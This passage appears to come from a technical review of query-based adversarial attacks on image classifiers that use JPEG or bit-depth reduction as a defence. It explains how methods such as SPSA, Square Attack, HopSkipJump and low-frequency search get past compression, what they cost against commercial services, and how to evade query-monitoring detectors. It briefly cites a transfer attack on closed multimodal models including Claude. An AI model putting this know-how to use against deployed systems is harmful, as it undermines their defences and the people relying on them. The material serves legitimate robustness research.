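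The attacker can use a wider probe. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) varied the settings of NES to spread the queries further apart and make them harder for a monitoring system to recognise, rather than to get through a compressor. It ran the attack 100 times at each setting, with up to 5 million queries per run.

But wide probes make the estimate less accurate. To smooth a step of 5, the attacker needs noise of about 4 levels on each pixel value, which is about the size of a common perturbation budget. To smooth a step of 29, they need about 22 levels. That much noise makes a picture visibly grainy, and the direction that raises the average loss over many grainy pictures may not fool the classifier on a nearly clean one. The attacker probably does best to smooth the small steps, which belong mostly to the coarse patterns, and ignore the large ones.

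A probe that is too wide or too narrow can increase the number of queries. If it is too wide, the loss curves between the two queried pictures, and the attacker has to average out differences unrelated to the slope at x. If it is too narrow, few coefficients cross a threshold, but each one that does causes a jump disproportionately large for the probe, so the estimates vary widely between random draws. *NATTACK* (2019) found that the performance of NES varied between networks and gave a similar explanation, that NES's gradient estimates are probably unstable on non-smooth networks.

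### SPSA with many queries

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) works like NES, but it moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down at random. For each value, it estimates the average effect of going from the lower setting to the higher while the others vary randomly.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* used SPSA to attack a classifier defended by JPEG compression at quality 75, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with a budget of 2/255. Adversarial examples made by running PGD on the classifier alone reduced the defended system's accuracy to 15%. SPSA queried the compressor and classifier together and reduced accuracy to 0%.

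That experiment used a probe of 0.01, which is 2.55 levels if pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as seems likely. A probe of that size moves a typical brightness coefficient by 1.7. Midway between thresholds, the smoothed slope is then 0.80 for a quantisation step of 5 and practically zero for a step of 29. SPSA could therefore estimate slopes for the coarse patterns through the compressor, and those patterns were evidently enough for the attack to succeed.

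The attack used many queries, though. Each step estimated the gradient from 8,192 random directions, with two queries per direction, so the maximum of 100 steps would take about 1.6 million queries per picture. Many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps, which is under about 160,000 queries. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a price of $2.40 per 1,000 queries for one commercial image classifier. At that price, 160,000 queries would have cost about $390.

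Sampling fewer directions weakens SPSA even without a compressor. On an undefended ResNet-50 at the same budget, with up to 300 steps, accuracy fell to 29% with 256 directions per step, to 2% with 2,048 and to 0% with 8,192. NES was within a percentage point of SPSA each time. So if a defended system still classifies a quarter of the pictures correctly under SPSA with a few hundred directions, an evaluator can't tell from that result whether the compressor helped.

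On small images, SPSA reduced an adversarially trained network with usable gradients to 51% accuracy, compared with 47% for PGD. SPSA can also fail if the defender adds noise. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) describes a defence that withstood SPSA only when it included random noise.

### Random search without a gradient estimate

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not estimate the gradient. The attack changes part of the picture at random, queries the model with the result, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The loss is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the attacker wants it below zero.

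The version for l-infinity budgets works as follows:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by the full budget, choosing the sign at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a random sign for each colour channel.
3. Add twice the budget to the channel inside the square, or subtract it, then clip the result so that each value again differs from the original by exactly the budget.
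4. Query the new picture. Keep it if the loss is lower than the best so far, and otherwise go back to the previous one.
5. Repeat, making the squares smaller on a fixed schedule, until the classifier makes a mistake or the queries run out.

Every change uses the whole budget unless clipping stops a value at the edge of the permitted range, 0 or 255. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this design because successful l-infinity perturbations usually change nearly every value by the full budget. They chose squares because convolutional networks, which process a picture through small sliding windows, are especially sensitive to them.

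Changes of this kind are large compared with JPEG's quantization steps. With a budget of 8/255, a value that goes from the lower limit to the upper one changes by 16 levels. If all three channels do so throughout an 8 by 8 block, the zero-frequency brightness coefficient moves by 128, or 16 steps at quality 75, where its step is 8. In a common configuration, the squares on a picture 224 pixels wide shrink from about 50 pixels across to about 3. Even a 3 by 3 square can move that coefficient by 18, or more than two steps.

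Andriushchenko and colleagues state that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack, because it uses no local gradient information. This is true of the zero slopes that rounding causes, but not in general, since random search, like other score-based attacks, can still fail when the system rounds or thresholds its scores. The paper's proof that random search converges assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't establish convergence on compressed targets.

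### Directions from a substitute model

The attacker can also use a substitute model to suggest directions and spend the queries on checking them. Cheng and colleagues call their method prior-guided random gradient-free estimation, or P-RGF. It builds on RGF, a close relative of NES that compares F(x + su) with F(x) and not with F(x − su). P-RGF tilts the random directions towards v, the gradient of a substitute:

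direction = √λ × v + √(1 − λ) × r

where r is a random direction at right angles to v, and λ runs from 0 (ignore the substitute) to 1 (follow it exactly). The attack estimates how well v agrees with the target's gradient and computes the best λ from that. Because estimates from random directions are so poor, a little agreement goes a long way. With 50 queries and a picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the formula sets λ to 1 once the cosine similarity reaches 0.019, and the attack then follows the substitute without sampling at all.

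Cheng and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 with and without JPEG, using an undefended ResNet-152 as the substitute. They allowed 10,000 queries per image and an l2 budget equivalent to a typical change of 8 levels per value.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Mean queries | Success, JPEG | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 95.5% | 1,718 | 47.3% | 3,114 |
| SPSA | not reported | not reported | 40.0% | 2,744 |
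| RGF | 97.7% | 1,309 | 41.5% | 3,126 |
| P-RGF | 98.1% | 745 | 61.4% | 2,419 |
| P-RGF with coarse noise | 99.1% | 649 | 81.1% | 2,120 |

JPEG halved the success rate of NES and nearly doubled the mean number of queries in its successful attacks. The mean excludes failed attacks, so it understates the extra work. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.05, JPEG reduced the success rate of NES from 87.5% to 29.9% and that of P-RGF from 93.8% to 44.8%. Compression therefore helps against an attacker who uses these methods and stops at 10,000 queries.

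SPSA succeeded on only 37.1% of pictures under that l-infinity budget, although in the earlier experiment it had defeated JPEG on every picture with a budget about a sixth as large. The classifiers may have differed, but the most likely reason is that SPSA had fewer queries this time. The earlier attack could use 16,384 queries for a single step, more than Cheng and colleagues allowed for a whole picture.

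P-RGF's advantage over RGF on the compressed target, 61.4% against 41.5%, came from the substitute, whose gradient does not pass through a compressor. The theory behind the choice of λ is less well supported for this target. It assumes that the target's loss is differentiable with a nonzero gradient, and it lets the probe width shrink towards zero. JPEG's rounding makes the loss change in steps, which breaks the first assumption and means that a very small probe usually leaves the loss unchanged. A simpler variant, which averages the substitute's gradient with an RGF estimate, did about as well as P-RGF on the undefended model and better on JPEG, at 69.4%.

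The attack in the last row draws its noise on a 50 by 50 grid and enlarges it to the size of the picture, so neighbouring pixels change together. This coarse noise helped even more than the substitute did. RGF with coarse noise and no substitute reached 70.4%.

### Large and small changes on the same targets

In *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Ma, Cheng and colleagues (2020) ran ten attacks against three compression defences. Each defence was placed in front of a ResNet-50 trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures. The attacks had a perturbation budget of 8/255 and at most 10,000 queries per picture.

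Their own attack, SWITCH, takes a step along the gradient of a substitute model and queries the result. If the loss moves the wrong way, it tries the opposite step and keeps the better of the two. A second version uses an RGF estimate made with 50 queries when neither step helps.

| Attack | ComDefend | Feature Distillation | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 31.3% | 10.2% | 3.2% |
| P-RGF | 37.3% | 25.2% | 10.2% |
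| Parsimonious | 83.9% | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| SignHunter | 87.6% | 40.3% | 99.5% |
| Square Attack | 36.1% | 99.5% | 97.9% |
| Substitute's gradient, no switching | 55.9% | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| SWITCH | 92.5% | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| SWITCH with RGF | 74.7% | 69.7% | 43.6% |

The JPEG column fits the staircase calculation well. RGF, which uses tiny probes, succeeded on 3.2% of pictures, compared with 85% to 96% on three undefended networks trained on the same data. Square Attack, Parsimonious and SignHunter search among perturbations that use the full budget at almost every value, and each succeeded on at least 96%. When Square Attack succeeded, it needed 301 queries on average, compared with 160 to 454 on the undefended networks. Random search is not enough by itself, however, because PPBA also uses it and succeeded on only 48% of pictures with JPEG.

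RGF estimates improved SWITCH on undefended networks but reduced its success rate against JPEG from 80.0% to 43.6%. Ma and colleagues call the estimates "almost useless" against these defences and suggest obfuscated gradients as the reason. Plain SWITCH also has an advantage when the loss changes in steps, because it accepts moves that leave the loss unchanged. It can therefore continue across a flat stretch until some coefficient crosses a threshold.

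The results in the other two columns are less consistent. Square Attack succeeded on 99.5% of pictures under Feature Distillation but only 36.1% under ComDefend, where its successes took just 57 queries on average. It seems to have either succeeded almost immediately or stopped making progress. SignHunter did well against ComDefend and badly against Feature Distillation. Testing ComDefend with Square Attack alone would have suggested that it stopped nearly two-thirds of attacks, but SWITCH succeeded on 92.5% of pictures.

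The two sets of experiments also differ on how badly gradient estimates do. On JPEG under an l-infinity budget, P-RGF reached 44.8% in Cheng and colleagues' tests and 10.2% in Ma and colleagues' tests. Ma and colleagues used a smaller budget, smaller pictures, a different classifier and their own translation of the code. Both figures are poor guides to how the attack would do under other test conditions.

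### A malware detector with reduced bit depth

A more recent result appears to support the opposite conclusion. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) describes a defence for a malware detector that classifies programs from 2,381 numerical features. The defence rounds the features to 8, 6 or 4 bits, using fewer bits when the detector is less certain. It measures certainty by running the network ten times with random parts switched off. When the detector is uncertain about a program, the defence also uses a separate set of raw features.

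Square Attack succeeded against this defence 24.3% of the time, compared with 31.5% for BPDA with averaging over the randomness. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi conclude that the robustness is genuine and does not come from gradient masking.

The query limit undermines that conclusion. Square Attack could make at most 5,000 queries, half the number in the image experiments, and the reported average was 2,847. That average can't include the failed attacks, because 75.7% of the attacks running to 5,000 queries would alone have brought it to at least 3,785. The successful attacks therefore used more than half the limit on average, which suggests that many of the others would have succeeded with more queries. BPDA was also cut short, at 50 steps.

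Square Attack was also an odd choice for this target. It changes squares of neighbouring pixels because convolutional networks are sensitive to them, but a list of malware features has no neighbouring pixels and the detector is not convolutional. The random switching also hinders the attack, which compares each new score with the best so far, so one lucky draw can produce a score that later changes fail to beat. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi do not report how Square Attack performs on the undefended detector, so its 24.3% could reflect the rounding, the randomness, the raw features or an unsuitable attack.

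They tested the rounding separately, though not with Square Attack. Across their attacks, the average success rate was 72.3% with no defence, 44.5% with adaptive rounding alone and 34.4% with the full system. They also argue that rounding to b bits makes the detector insensitive to any change smaller than 2^(7 − b), which is half a step. This is true only for a value in the middle of its interval, as with JPEG's coefficients, and an attacker who can read the scores can find which values lie close to a threshold.

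## What if the attacker sees only the final label?

A label-only attacker can get past JPEG or three-bit rounding but needs far more queries than on an undefended classifier, and the best-known early label-only attack made no progress. These attacks work at the border between two classes, where a small change can switch the label.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first effective label-only attack on deep networks that classify ImageNet pictures. Most attacks start from the original picture and look for a mistake. The Boundary Attack starts from a mistake and works back towards the original:

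1. Start from a picture that the classifier gets wrong. For an untargeted attack this can be random pixel values, and for a targeted attack it is a picture of the target class.
2. Add random noise whose size is a small fraction δ of the current distance to the original. Then adjust the result so that it is exactly as far from the original as before, which makes this a sideways step.
3. Query the classifier. If it now returns the correct class, discard the step and draw new noise.
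4. If it is still wrong, move the picture towards the original by a small fraction ε of the distance, and query again.
5. Keep the new picture only if the classifier still gets it wrong, then go back to step 2.

The attacker holds a working adversarial example throughout, so they can stop at any time. The attack tunes both step sizes, δ and ε, as it runs. A smooth border is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways steps from a point on it should end on the wrong-class side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack reduces δ. If half or more do, it increases δ. The attack has converged when ε shrinks to zero.

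On an undefended ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack found perturbations with a median squared change of 0.0000001 per value. The median for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that works, was 0.00000022. But the Boundary Attack ran the network about 1.2 million times per picture, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for Carlini–Wagner. It needs far fewer runs if the attacker only wants a change that people won't notice.

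Brendel and colleagues argued that label-only attacks are immune to gradient masking. They tested this claim on defensive distillation, a training method that pushes a network's probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that its gradients vanish. The fast gradient sign method failed completely on the distilled networks. The label-only Boundary Attack succeeded, with a median squared change of 0.0042 on handwritten digits (0.0036 without distillation) and 0.000013 on small photographs (0.0000056 without).

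That result is weak evidence about compression. Saturated probabilities hide the slope of the score but leave a smooth border between the classes that the attack can follow, while a compressor changes the shape of that border.

### Estimating a direction from labels

When the Boundary Attack rejects a step, it discards the result of that query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the results of failed steps as well. Each round of the attack has three parts.

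The first is a binary search. The attack repeatedly halves the gap between a misclassified picture and the original until it has a picture x just on the wrong side of the border. In the second part, it draws random directions u of length 1 and queries x + δu for each, where δ is now the length of the probe. It records φ = +1 if the classifier is wrong and φ = −1 if it is right, and computes

estimated direction = average of (φ − mean φ) × u

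The average adds directions that lead to a mistake and subtracts directions that lead to the correct class, so both kinds push it away from the correct class. Subtracting the mean makes the estimate less noisy when x is not exactly on the border and one answer is more common than the other. If the border is smooth, the expected estimate approaches the direction of the true gradient as δ shrinks.

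In the third part, the attack jumps in the estimated direction. In round t, it first tries a jump equal to the current distance divided by √t, then halves the jump until the classifier is wrong. The next round starts from that point.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median adversarial distance, which is the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far. Distances are l2 norms, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

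| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

They also attacked several defences, including distillation, a classifier that votes over random points around the picture, and a model that turns the picture black and white before classifying it. They concluded that masked gradients and non-differentiability do not stop HopSkipJump. However, all of these tests used 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and JPEG on a full-sized photograph is a harder target.

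### How rounding obstructs both attacks

When a picture is compressed before it is classified, its label depends only on the rounded coefficients. All pictures that round to the same coefficients get the same label, so the space of possible pictures divides into cells with one label each. The border between two classes follows the walls of these cells in steps.

HopSkipJump's probes are far too short for a staircase. Their length δ is the current distance divided by the number of values in the picture. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels at an l2 distance of 12, a probe changes a typical value by about 0.00005 of a level on the 0–255 scale. JPEG's smallest brightness step at quality 75 is 5, about a hundred thousand times larger. (A probe this small wouldn't even survive being saved in an ordinary image file, which stores whole levels.)

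The binary search still finds a point where the label switches, but it switches there because a coefficient, usually just one, has reached a rounding threshold. The probes cross only that threshold, so the estimate leans towards the cosine pattern of one coefficient in one block and contains no information about the others. Each round uses at least 100 probes, and the number grows with the square root of the round number, so 30,000 queries allow fewer than 60 rounds. Learning about one value at a time may be good enough for a digit with 784 pixels, but it is hopeless for a photograph with 150,528 values.

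The attacker can use longer probes. Chen and colleagues had to loosen the binary search for the voting classifier because randomness blurred the decision boundary. Longer probes against JPEG would bring the same trade-off as in NES, since noise large enough to cross the bigger quantisation steps also moves the queries far from the attacked image.

The Boundary Attack takes longer steps, but rounding erases many of those too. If a sideways step leaves all the rounded coefficients unchanged, the classifier receives the same picture and returns the same wrong label. The attack then accepts the step, although the query reveals nothing new. When the attack accepts so many steps, it increases δ, which lengthens its sideways steps and partly corrects the problem.

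JPEG also hinders the attack by removing noise, which the attack starts from and keeps adding. Suppose the perturbation has shrunk to a typical change of 8 levels per value. It then changes a typical brightness coefficient by 5.4. At quality 75, half of the 64 quantisation steps are 29 or more, so a coefficient near zero with one of these steps has to change by at least 14.5 to avoid being rounded back to zero. Fewer than one in a hundred do. JPEG therefore deletes most of the fine part of the perturbation, and the classifier probably recognises the picture again. The attack then stays further from the original picture, where the noise is strong enough to survive compression. To get closer, it would have to move the perturbation into coarse patterns, which make up very little of random pixel noise.

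### Searching only smooth patterns

*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) restricts the noise to low frequencies. (Guo was also the first author of the 2017 work on input transformations.) The method uses the cosine transform on the whole picture, one colour channel at a time, whereas JPEG uses it on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. To make a random step, it fills in only the coarsest coefficients, up to a fraction r of the range in each direction, sets the rest to zero, and transforms back into pixels. The resulting noise looks like soft patches of colour.

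With r = 1/8, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels keeps 28 by 28 coefficients in each of three channels. This reduces the search space by a factor of 64, from 150,528 dimensions to 2,352.

A smaller space helps only if it still contains adversarial examples. Guo, Frank and Weinberger first added random noise to 1,000 ImageNet pictures and counted how often it fooled ResNet-50. Noise with r near 1/8 did so most often, and unrestricted noise least often. They then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, with full access to the gradients, inside each restricted space:

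| Ratio r | Dimensions | Success rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unrestricted) | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

At r = 1/8, the attack still worked on every picture, but the mean squared error rose by a factor of 2.5, which makes the l2 distance about 1.6 times as large. At smaller values of r, the space becomes too small for the attack to work on some pictures.

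Smooth noise is also more likely to survive JPEG's quantisation. If the l2 norm stays the same while the number of coefficients falls by a factor of 64, each remaining coefficient is about √64 = 8 times larger. The noise barely varies within a JPEG block, so it mostly changes the block's zero-frequency coefficient and the lowest non-zero frequencies, where the quantisation steps for brightness at quality 75 are only 8 and 6 respectively.

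A perturbation with a typical change of 8 levels per value, as in the earlier example, moves a block's zero-frequency brightness coefficient by about 5.4 if it is spread over all frequencies, which is less than one quantisation step. A perturbation with the same l2 norm confined to low frequencies (r = 1/8) moves the coefficient by about 33, or four steps, and most of it survives compression.

This reasoning doesn't apply to bit-depth reduction, which rounds every pixel value with the same spacing whatever the pattern. Smooth noise probably helps there because it moves neighbouring pixels together. With thresholds 36 levels apart, a sideways step of 1.6 levels takes only about one value in 28 across a threshold. Under pixel noise, some of those values jump up and others jump down, so the jumps largely cancel over a patch of the picture, whereas under smooth noise they all jump the same way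 and the whole patch becomes brighter or darker.

### The test on JPEG and three-bit rounding

Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested the ordinary Boundary Attack and their low-frequency version against ResNet-50, with its input first passed through either JPEG at quality 75 or three-bit rounding. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the defended classifier got right before the attack, so that mistakes caused by the compression alone did not count as successes. The attacker learned only whether the label was still the original one, and could make up to 30,000 queries per picture. An attack counted as successful if the mean squared error was below 0.001, which is equivalent to an l2 distance of 12.27, or a typical change of 8 levels per pixel value.

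The ordinary Boundary Attack made no progress against either defence. The low-frequency version reduced the average error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries in both cases. Unlike later attacks designed around a known compressor, it used no knowledge of the transformation.

Compression still meant that the attack needed many more queries. Without a defence, the low-frequency version reached an error of 0.001 after a median of 1,128 queries, compared with 4,020 for the ordinary version. The low-frequency version's average error fell to 0.00032 after an average of 2,926 queries. With compression, the average error was still around 0.001 after 30,000 queries, so the defence increased the number needed more than tenfold. An average so close to the 0.001 limit also suggests that many pictures had not yet reached it. Both versions failed on one of the paper's sample pictures.

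The two versions differ in more than frequency, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The ordinary attack adjusts the size of its sideways steps, δ, and checks each step with a query. The low-frequency version fixes δ at 0.2 and skips that check, so it gets 30,000 iterations from the same budget instead of 15,000. It also runs several values of r in parallel (1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32) and drops the less successful half of the runs every 500 iterations. A run with ordinary pixel noise and δ fixed at 0.2 would have shown how much of the gain came from the long steps.

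Frequency probably accounts for most of it. At an l2 distance of 12.27, a pixel-noise step with δ = 0.2 moves a typical brightness coefficient by about 1.1, while the same step at r = 1/8 moves the zero-frequency coefficient by about 6.7. Coarse noise also helped RGF against JPEG in the score-based tests by Cheng and colleagues, which supports this explanation.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger also gave NES low-frequency noise, with r = 1/2. In targeted attacks on an undefended ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 94.7% to 98.6% and cut the median number of queries from 22,389 to 12,444. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes a transfer attack that also steers perturbations towards low frequencies. When images were JPEG-compressed at quality 75 before reaching Claude, this attack's success rate was 9.3 percentage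 points higher than that of an earlier attack.

The 2018 paper's claim that JPEG and bit-depth reduction had shown no earlier weakness to closed-box attacks is too strong, because SPSA had already defeated JPEG earlier that year. But SPSA needed scores and far more queries per picture, so the low-frequency attack was still a large advance for an attacker with only labels.

### Google Cloud Vision

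Guo, Frank and Weinberger also attacked Google Cloud Vision, the image labeller that Ilyas and colleagues had fooled using its scores. Their attack used only the top label on the list that the service returns. They counted an attack as a success if the new top label was not on the original list and the mean squared error was at most 0.001.

The demonstration used one picture, whose top label was "dog breed". The low-frequency version of the attack changed this to "close-up" with no visible difference from the original, and the perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries. The ordinary version had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000 queries.

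A single picture can't give a success rate. "Close-up" may also accurately describe a photograph of a dog, so the attack changed the label without necessarily causing a mistake. Nobody outside Google knew what the service did to pictures before classifying them, so the demonstration isn't evidence about compression in particular.

Newer attacks need fewer queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, tested a label-only attack called DPAttack on Google Cloud Vision with random ImageNet pictures. With an l-infinity budget of 0.05, or about 13 levels, one version changed the label of 91% of the pictures, using 23 queries on average, and another changed the label of all of them, using 19. An earlier attack, ADBA, changed the label of 53%. The better version of DPAttack also succeeded on 100% of pictures on Imagga's service,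 90% on Baidu's and 75% on Tencent's.

### Label-only attacks since 2025

ADBA and its predecessor RayS should suit a compressed target because both try large, coarse changes first, which rounding is least likely to erase. RayS moves every value in the picture up or down by the same amount and finds the smallest amount that changes the label. It then reverses the direction for a large group of values, keeps the reversal if a smaller amount now changes the label, and repeats this with smaller and smaller groups. ADBA saves queries by comparing two such reversals directly.

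*Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports results for both attacks under JPEG and bit-depth reduction, and they look bad for the attacker. It used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and at most 1,000 queries.

| Attack | No defence | JPEG | Reduced bit depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 93.23% | 41.12% | 23.17% |
| ADBA | 98.74% | 23.69% | 21.38% |

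But these attacks seem to have queried the classifier without any defence. The paper describes making the adversarial pictures on ResNet-50, then measuring how many still worked after a defence had processed them. An attack that stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake leaves its picture close to the decision boundary, where JPEG's small changes can easily push it back across. The table therefore shows how often finished pictures still work after passing through a compressor that the attacker never queried. An attacker who queries a real defended service gets labels that already reflect the compression, and can keep searching until a picture works. The paper also gives conflicting success rates for its own attack under reduced bit depth, 78.10% in the table and 45.15% in the text.

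DPAttack looks even better suited to getting through JPEG. Like JPEG, it applies the cosine transform to blocks of the picture. It then adds random noise at each frequency, matching the amount the clean picture varies at that frequency. Natural pictures vary most in coarse patterns, so most of the noise goes where JPEG's rounding steps are smallest. The attack then keeps only the sign of the change to each value, so all values move by the same amount.

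Building this first direction takes no queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, the average l-infinity distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 in this direction and 0.363 in a Gaussian noise direction. With a perturbation limit of 0.05, the attack succeeded on 55.0% of images within 50 queries and 97.5% within 1,000.

Liu and colleagues report a success rate of only 21.0% for HopSkipJump within 5,000 queries at the same l-infinity budget of 0.05. That is hard to reconcile with the original HopSkipJump paper, which reports a median l-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on an ImageNet ResNet-50. More than half of those attacks would have met the 0.05 budget. Liu and colleagues may have used a version of HopSkipJump designed for the l2 norm, and their figures probably understate how well the attack works.

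The main tests of DPAttack, RayS and ADBA used two defences, adversarial training and a monitor that looks for similar queries. Running these attacks with every query compressed as a JPEG would show whether compression still raises the number of queries needed tenfold, as it did for the low-frequency Boundary Attack in 2018. If it did, an attack that needs about 20 queries would need a few hundred, which is still few for a service that accepts queries from the public.

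## What does an attacker gain by learning which compression is used?

An attacker who knows that a service uses JPEG, and at what quality, can fool it with smaller changes to a picture than if the service used no compression. *Preprocessors Matter!* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2023) measured this with label-only attacks on a ResNet-18, allowing 5,000 queries for each of 1,000 test pictures. Without compression, HopSkipJump reached a mean adversarial distance of 3.6 in the l2 norm, a typical change of 2.4 levels per pixel value. With JPEG at quality 60 applied before the classifier, the distance was 9.2 if the attacker ignored the compression and 1.5 if the attacker took it into account.

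Knowing which compression was used helped the attacker less against learned compressors. With one called Hyperprior in front of the classifier, the distance was 25.1 for the unaware attacker and 15.8 for the aware one, which was still about four times the distance without compression.

### Why ignorance wastes queries

Some preprocessors give the same output for many different inputs, as JPEG does by rounding. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini call this property invariance. An attack that doesn't account for it wastes queries on changes that never reach the classifier.

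The waste is easiest to calculate for resizing. Most classifiers accept pictures of one fixed size, so a service shrinks larger ones first. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels across to 224 with the "nearest" method keeps 50,176 of its 1,048,576 pixels and drops the rest. If an attacker spreads noise over the whole picture, about 95% of the noise's squared size is on the dropped pixels. The l2 norm is the square root of that squared size, so the perturbation should be about √(1,048,576 ÷ 50,176) = 4.6 times as large as it needs to be. In the experiment, HopSkipJump's distance was 16.5 without knowledge of the resizing and 3.7 with it, a ratio of 4.5.

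### Getting around a crop or a resize

The aware attack on resizing, called the Bypassing Attack, has two phases. The attacker first shrinks the picture on their own computer and submits the small version. The resizer doesn't change a picture that already has the right size, so any label-only attack can proceed as if the resizer weren't there.

The attacker then needs a full-size adversarial picture, and looks for the one closest to the original that shrinks to the small one. For a crop, this means putting the original border back. Resizing is a linear operation, so the smallest full-size change has an exact formula:

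full-size change = M⁺ × (change to the small picture)

M is the matrix that shrinks the picture, and M⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which picks the smallest change that has the desired effect.

The Bypassing Attack assumes that the attacker knows the output size and the resizing method, that the service accepts pictures of that size, and that processing a picture a second time changes nothing. When these assumptions held, choosing the right preprocessor mattered more than choosing the right attack. The older Boundary Attack reached a distance of 4.7 with knowledge of the resizing, while HopSkipJump without that knowledge got no closer than 16.5.

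Knowing which compression is used doesn't always bring the attacker's distance all the way back to 3.6, even for resizing. Bilinear resizing averages four neighbouring pixels, so an attacker has to change several pixels to change one pixel of the small picture. With bilinear resizing from 1,024 pixels, the distance was 6.0 for the aware attack and 25.5 for the unaware attack.

### Steering the search through JPEG

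An attacker can't get around rounding in the same way. HopSkipJump has to try small changes in many directions, but the images that JPEG leaves unchanged form a grid too coarse for a small change to turn one into another.

*Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2021) proposed an earlier method, scaling-aware noise sampling (SNS), which still searches among full-size pictures and changes only the random noise. SNS draws noise at the small size that the classifier receives, then uses one gradient of the resizer to find full-size noise with roughly the same effect. The attacker can compute this gradient on their own copy of the resizer, without access to the classifier. A rough match is good enough because the noise is random. In a test on 50 pictures of faces, solving for an exact match improved the distance only from 1.72 to 1.68.

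With 10,000 queries per picture, SNS reduced HopSkipJump's median distance on ImageNet pictures from 1.42 to 0.45, a factor of 3.2. This is close to the expected factor of three, because Gao and colleagues shrank the pictures by a factor of three with a method that uses only one pixel in nine at that ratio.

They also tried SNS on Tencent's commercial image service, with 3,000 queries per picture at a cost of $1.18. It succeeded on 51.7% of pictures, compared with 21.8% for ordinary HopSkipJump on small pictures. But their distance measure divides the change by the shrinking factor, which favours the attack on large pictures.

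Gao and colleagues then put a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, in front of the resizer. Like rounding, the filter often erases small changes. HopSkipJump's median distance after 10,000 queries was 6.01 with the filter's ordinary gradient and 1.24 with a smoother approximation. Gao and colleagues note that replacing the filter with the identity, as BPDA often does, would not let the attack exploit the resizer.

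The Biased-Gradient Attack of Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini extends the idea to preprocessors of any kind. It draws more of its probes in directions to which the compressor is sensitive, so fewer of them disappear in the rounding. Once the search has found an adversarial picture, a recovery phase looks for a closer one, z, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖z − x‖² + λ × ‖g(z) − g(x′)‖²

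Here x is the original picture, x′ is the adversarial picture from the search, and g is the compressor. The first term keeps z close to x, and the second keeps the compressed version of z close to one that fooled the classifier. The attack tries up to ten values of the weight λ, at one query each, to find the smallest that still produces a mistake.

The attacker needs a copy of the compressor and a usable gradient for it. JPEG's true gradient is zero, so the attacker uses a smooth approximation instead. The attacker still has no access to the classifier's internals.

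### What the knowledge was worth

The table gives mean adversarial distances after 5,000 queries. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJump that draws its noise at low resolution and enlarges it.

| Compressor and attack | Unaware | SNS | Biased-Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit rounding, untargeted HopSkipJump | 9.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| 4-bit rounding, targeted QEBA | 56.4 | 57.2 | 28.8 |
| JPEG quality 60, untargeted HopSkipJump | 9.2 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
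| JPEG quality 60, targeted HopSkipJump | 63.2 | 44.5 | 25.1 |
| JPEG quality 60, targeted QEBA | 52.7 | 44.6 | 21.0 |
| Hyperprior, untargeted HopSkipJump | 25.1 | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| Hyperprior, targeted HopSkipJump | 92.0 | 83.6 | 75.2 |
| Hyperprior, targeted QEBA | 78.6 | 78.9 | 75.8 |

For the targeted attacks, a resize that the attacker can bypass is a reasonable substitute for having no preprocessor. With "nearest" resizing, the Bypassing Attack reached 33.3 with HopSkipJump and 19.4 with QEBA. An attacker who knew that JPEG was used did better than against a classifier with no preprocessor when using HopSkipJump, and about as well when using QEBA. JPEG therefore gave no protection against an attacker who knew about it in any of the three tests.

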